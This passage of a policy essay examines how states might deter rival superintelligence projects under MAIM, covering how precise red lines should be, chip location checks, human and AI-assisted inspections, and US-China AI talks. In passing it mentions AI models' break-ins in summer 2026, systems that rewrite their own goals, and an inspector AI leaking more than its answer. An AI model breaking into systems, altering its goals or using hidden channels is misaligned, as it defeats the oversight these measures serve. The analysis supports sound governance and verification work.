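The failure on the first condition is the most serious, because a careful rival could avoid the policy altogether. A lower size limit would catch more sites, but A would have to find them and inspect many more ordinary businesses. A trigger on chip purchases would make splitting the work less useful, since B would need roughly the same number of chips however it arranged them.

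Abecassis has some evidence that a response may only delay a project. In two tabletop exercises about superintelligence, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, which slowed both sides but stopped neither. He had not yet seen unrestricted sabotage, or even open attack, halt AI development in such an exercise, though he acknowledges that his sample is limited.

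A delay may still deter a cautious government. Abecassis points out that leaders often avoid risks even when the expected gain is positive, so a high chance of losing an enormous investment could put them off. But he thinks fear of a rival could lead them to take risks they would normally reject. Where private firms do the research, a government may let them continue because it worries that intervening would spoil its own chance of winning.

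### How precise the lines should be

A could publish the whole policy, including the 200-megawatt limit, or say only that it will not tolerate a bid for dominance. Abecassis favours clear lines because the rival must know what to avoid and the deterring state must detect violations accurately. Hendrycks and Khoja treat precise lines as one of three tools, alongside deliberate ambiguity and ongoing communication, and say that MAIM uses all of them.

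Hendrycks and Khoja support ambiguity by citing tax law, which they describe as particularly fragile and as one of the few areas of law without flexible terms such as "reasonable". A published compute limit invites avoidance, as precise tax rules do. They would begin with ambiguous lines and use detailed talks to clarify how each state would respond to specific developments. If the talks failed, the rival would learn from mild early measures that it had crossed a line.

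Delaney doubts that there is a definite moment when an AI project becomes dangerous enough to attack. But he notes that nobody has specified exactly what a Russian jet or drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down. He thinks Russia is still deterred, since it would probably be more aggressive if it knew that incursions would go unpunished.

The NATO example is a better argument for ambiguity about the response than for ambiguity about the condition that triggers it. Radar operators can see the aircraft and know where the border is, so the main uncertainty is what the response will be. The same is true of Taiwan, since everyone would recognise an invasion. With AI, a rival may not know how the deterring state will respond or whether anyone thinks it has crossed the line.

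A mild measure also makes a poor message if it is anonymous, because a rival that mistakes the damage for an accident won't learn where the line is. Hendrycks and Khoja may be right that MAIM works even if nobody can tell who disrupted a project, since the risk of disruption is itself a deterrent. But in Abecassis's exercises, players seem to have treated secret sabotage as a routine setback rather than a warning. If A wants a penalty to send a message, it should tell B privately what the penalty is for and how to end it.

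Verbal warnings alone may not be enough either. Delaney writes that China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them, so the United States might wrongly dismiss a new one as a bluff. He thinks that escalating gradually from mild measures to harsher ones would show that China was serious and leave time to negotiate.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the more basic objection that such a regime can deter rivals only if they already believe in it. If B's leaders think superintelligence is science fiction, they will see a penalty for pursuing it as unprovoked hostility and may retaliate. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

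Some Chinese experts take part of the danger seriously. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* describes a forum in Hong Kong where panellists reportedly agreed that the industry was already dealing with AI systems that build their successors. Gao Wen, a member of a Chinese national advisory committee, opposed slowing AI as a whole but said restrictions should target systems that could rewrite their own goals. There is therefore some common ground on which systems to worry about, but that is far from accepting that another country may punish China for building one.

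Hendrycks and Khoja reply that ideas about strategy change as dangers become clearer, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. But a government drafting a policy now can't assume that its rival has already changed its mind. Well before penalising anyone for the activity, the government would have to explain why it considers the activity dangerous.

A's best compromise is probably to be exact about the early stages and vague about the last one. B can't comply unless it knows which sites to list, when to reply and what inspectors would want to see, but it can comply without knowing how severe the strongest response would be or what day it would begin. A can also publish a general capability threshold and keep its tests private, which makes it harder for B to train a model to fail them.

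### What verification could add

In the example, A relied on spies for the most important sign. Verification, meaning checks the rival agrees to, could replace some of that spying. Hendrycks and Khoja mention location checks on chips and AI-assisted data centre inspections. Ordinary human inspection is another option.

A chip can help prove where it is by answering a coded signal from a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the answer returns within four milliseconds, the chip must be within 600 kilometres of the server. The owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the answer, but cannot make it seem nearer unless someone copies the chip's secret code to another machine. Several servers in different places can narrow down the location.

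A location check would help with activity triggers, since A could notice thousands of chips gathering at a site that B had not listed. It would not show what the chips were doing or who was using them. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* describes new American restrictions on access to advanced processors through overseas data centres, where Chinese organisations can rent computing power without buying the chips. A location check would not detect the Chinese customer in such a case, even if it located the chips correctly.

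Human inspectors can count chips, look for undeclared equipment and, if they stay on site, help distinguish training from ordinary use. They could test a capability trigger only if B let them run its unreleased model, which a company would probably resist more than a site inspection. They could help with an intent trigger by checking whether a site was being used as its owner claimed, but they could not rule out a secret order.

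An AI inspector that released only a short answer could protect B's secrets, provided both countries had examined the inspector beforehand. For example, it could run an agreed set of research tasks on B's model and report only whether the model passed. A would still need to be sure that B had presented its best model, and B would need to be sure that the inspector had no hidden way to send out more than the answer.

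| Check | Capability trigger | Activity trigger | Intent trigger | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location | No direct help | Could reveal undeclared clusters | Could expose a false declaration | Early; resistance to tampering by a state is the hard part |
| Human inspection | Helps only if inspectors can test the model | Could count chips and examine their use | Could check a stated purpose against the work on site | The most mature, but it needs the rival's consent |
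| AI-assisted inspection | Could report a pass or fail on an unreleased model | Could report whether a site is training a prohibited model | Little help beyond checking work on site | Speculative |

In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja described work on implementing location checks and AI-assisted inspections as "early yet promising", and tamper-resistant chips are expected to take years, according to the MIRI treaty. To apply a policy in 2026, A therefore has to rely on human inspectors or on what it can see from outside.

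Inspections also face Abecassis's objection that demanding them by threat is circular, because a state needs inspections before it can make such threats credibly. He adds that states have reason to resist such blackmail, and that anyone who did obtain transparency through coercion would have to scrutinise it very carefully. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can begin with each country's own intelligence and means of disruption, and later develop into international verification. In their view, the threat gives states a strong reason to set up inspections, which they wouldn't hurry to do otherwise.

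The graduated policy avoids part of the circularity. A satellite image is enough to justify requesting an inspection, and a refusal is enough to justify a limited penalty, because A can observe both without B's help. The objection still applies at the last stage, where A needs to know what an unreleased model can do and B has refused to show it. A good spy could find out, but A can't count on having one.

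A could also offer something in exchange for inspections. Abecassis suggests studying threats combined with inducements and promises to share the benefits of AI. Delaney thinks a country worried enough to sabotage its rival would probably also agree to limit its own projects, which would make the rival more willing to accept a deal. A could therefore open its own sites to inspection on the same terms. Delaney warns that if neither side is confident that the other is complying, each will be under pressure to break the agreement first. He recommends research on verification whether or not one supports MAIM.

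### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China already have some places where they could discuss triggers, though neither has publicly described any of them as being for that purpose. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that the two countries held their first dialogue on AI during trade consultations in September. After President Xi's visit to Washington later that month, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that they would establish a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with another round in November.

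It is unclear whether the November round took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gave the date as 27 November and said preparations were under way. In December, Free Press Journal called the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel unclear. It cited a report that the American treasury secretary Scott Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, who were leading the talks, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on the issue at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen.

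If the dialogue continues, it could help most with capability triggers. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Agreed tests would at least let both governments interpret a score the same way. Gilad Abiri's opinion piece in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Neither proposal would cover a model that a laboratory kept for its own research, unless the tests and requirements also applied before internal use.

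The talks also provide intelligence. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports former officials' view that the talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Beijing presumably hopes to learn similar things about the United States, so each side has reason both to send well-informed experts and to limit what they say.

The incident channel could reduce false alarms from activity triggers, particularly when a laboratory hardens its sites. When OpenAI and Anthropic tightened security after their models' break-ins in the summer of 2026, an American official could have used such a channel to explain why. But Berkowitz reports that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, told the Hong Kong forum that the two countries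 should align their definitions of AI accidents and decide which ones they must report. His proposal would give both governments a short list of events to explain before anyone treated them as hostile.

Meetings between leaders mainly provide evidence about intent. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi told Trump on 19 November that AI must always remain under human control. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement after the talks included this. TechRadar adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding is a useful sign of what both leaders are willing to say, but they could break it with few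 consequences.

The US and Chinese militaries have their own channels for talking to each other, which could matter if a dispute over an AI project became a wider crisis. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that a working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and that the two militaries later reviewed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air. Those rules help a captain judge whether an approaching ship is behaving normally, but the two countries have no comparable published rules for a data centre that suddenly doubles its power use.
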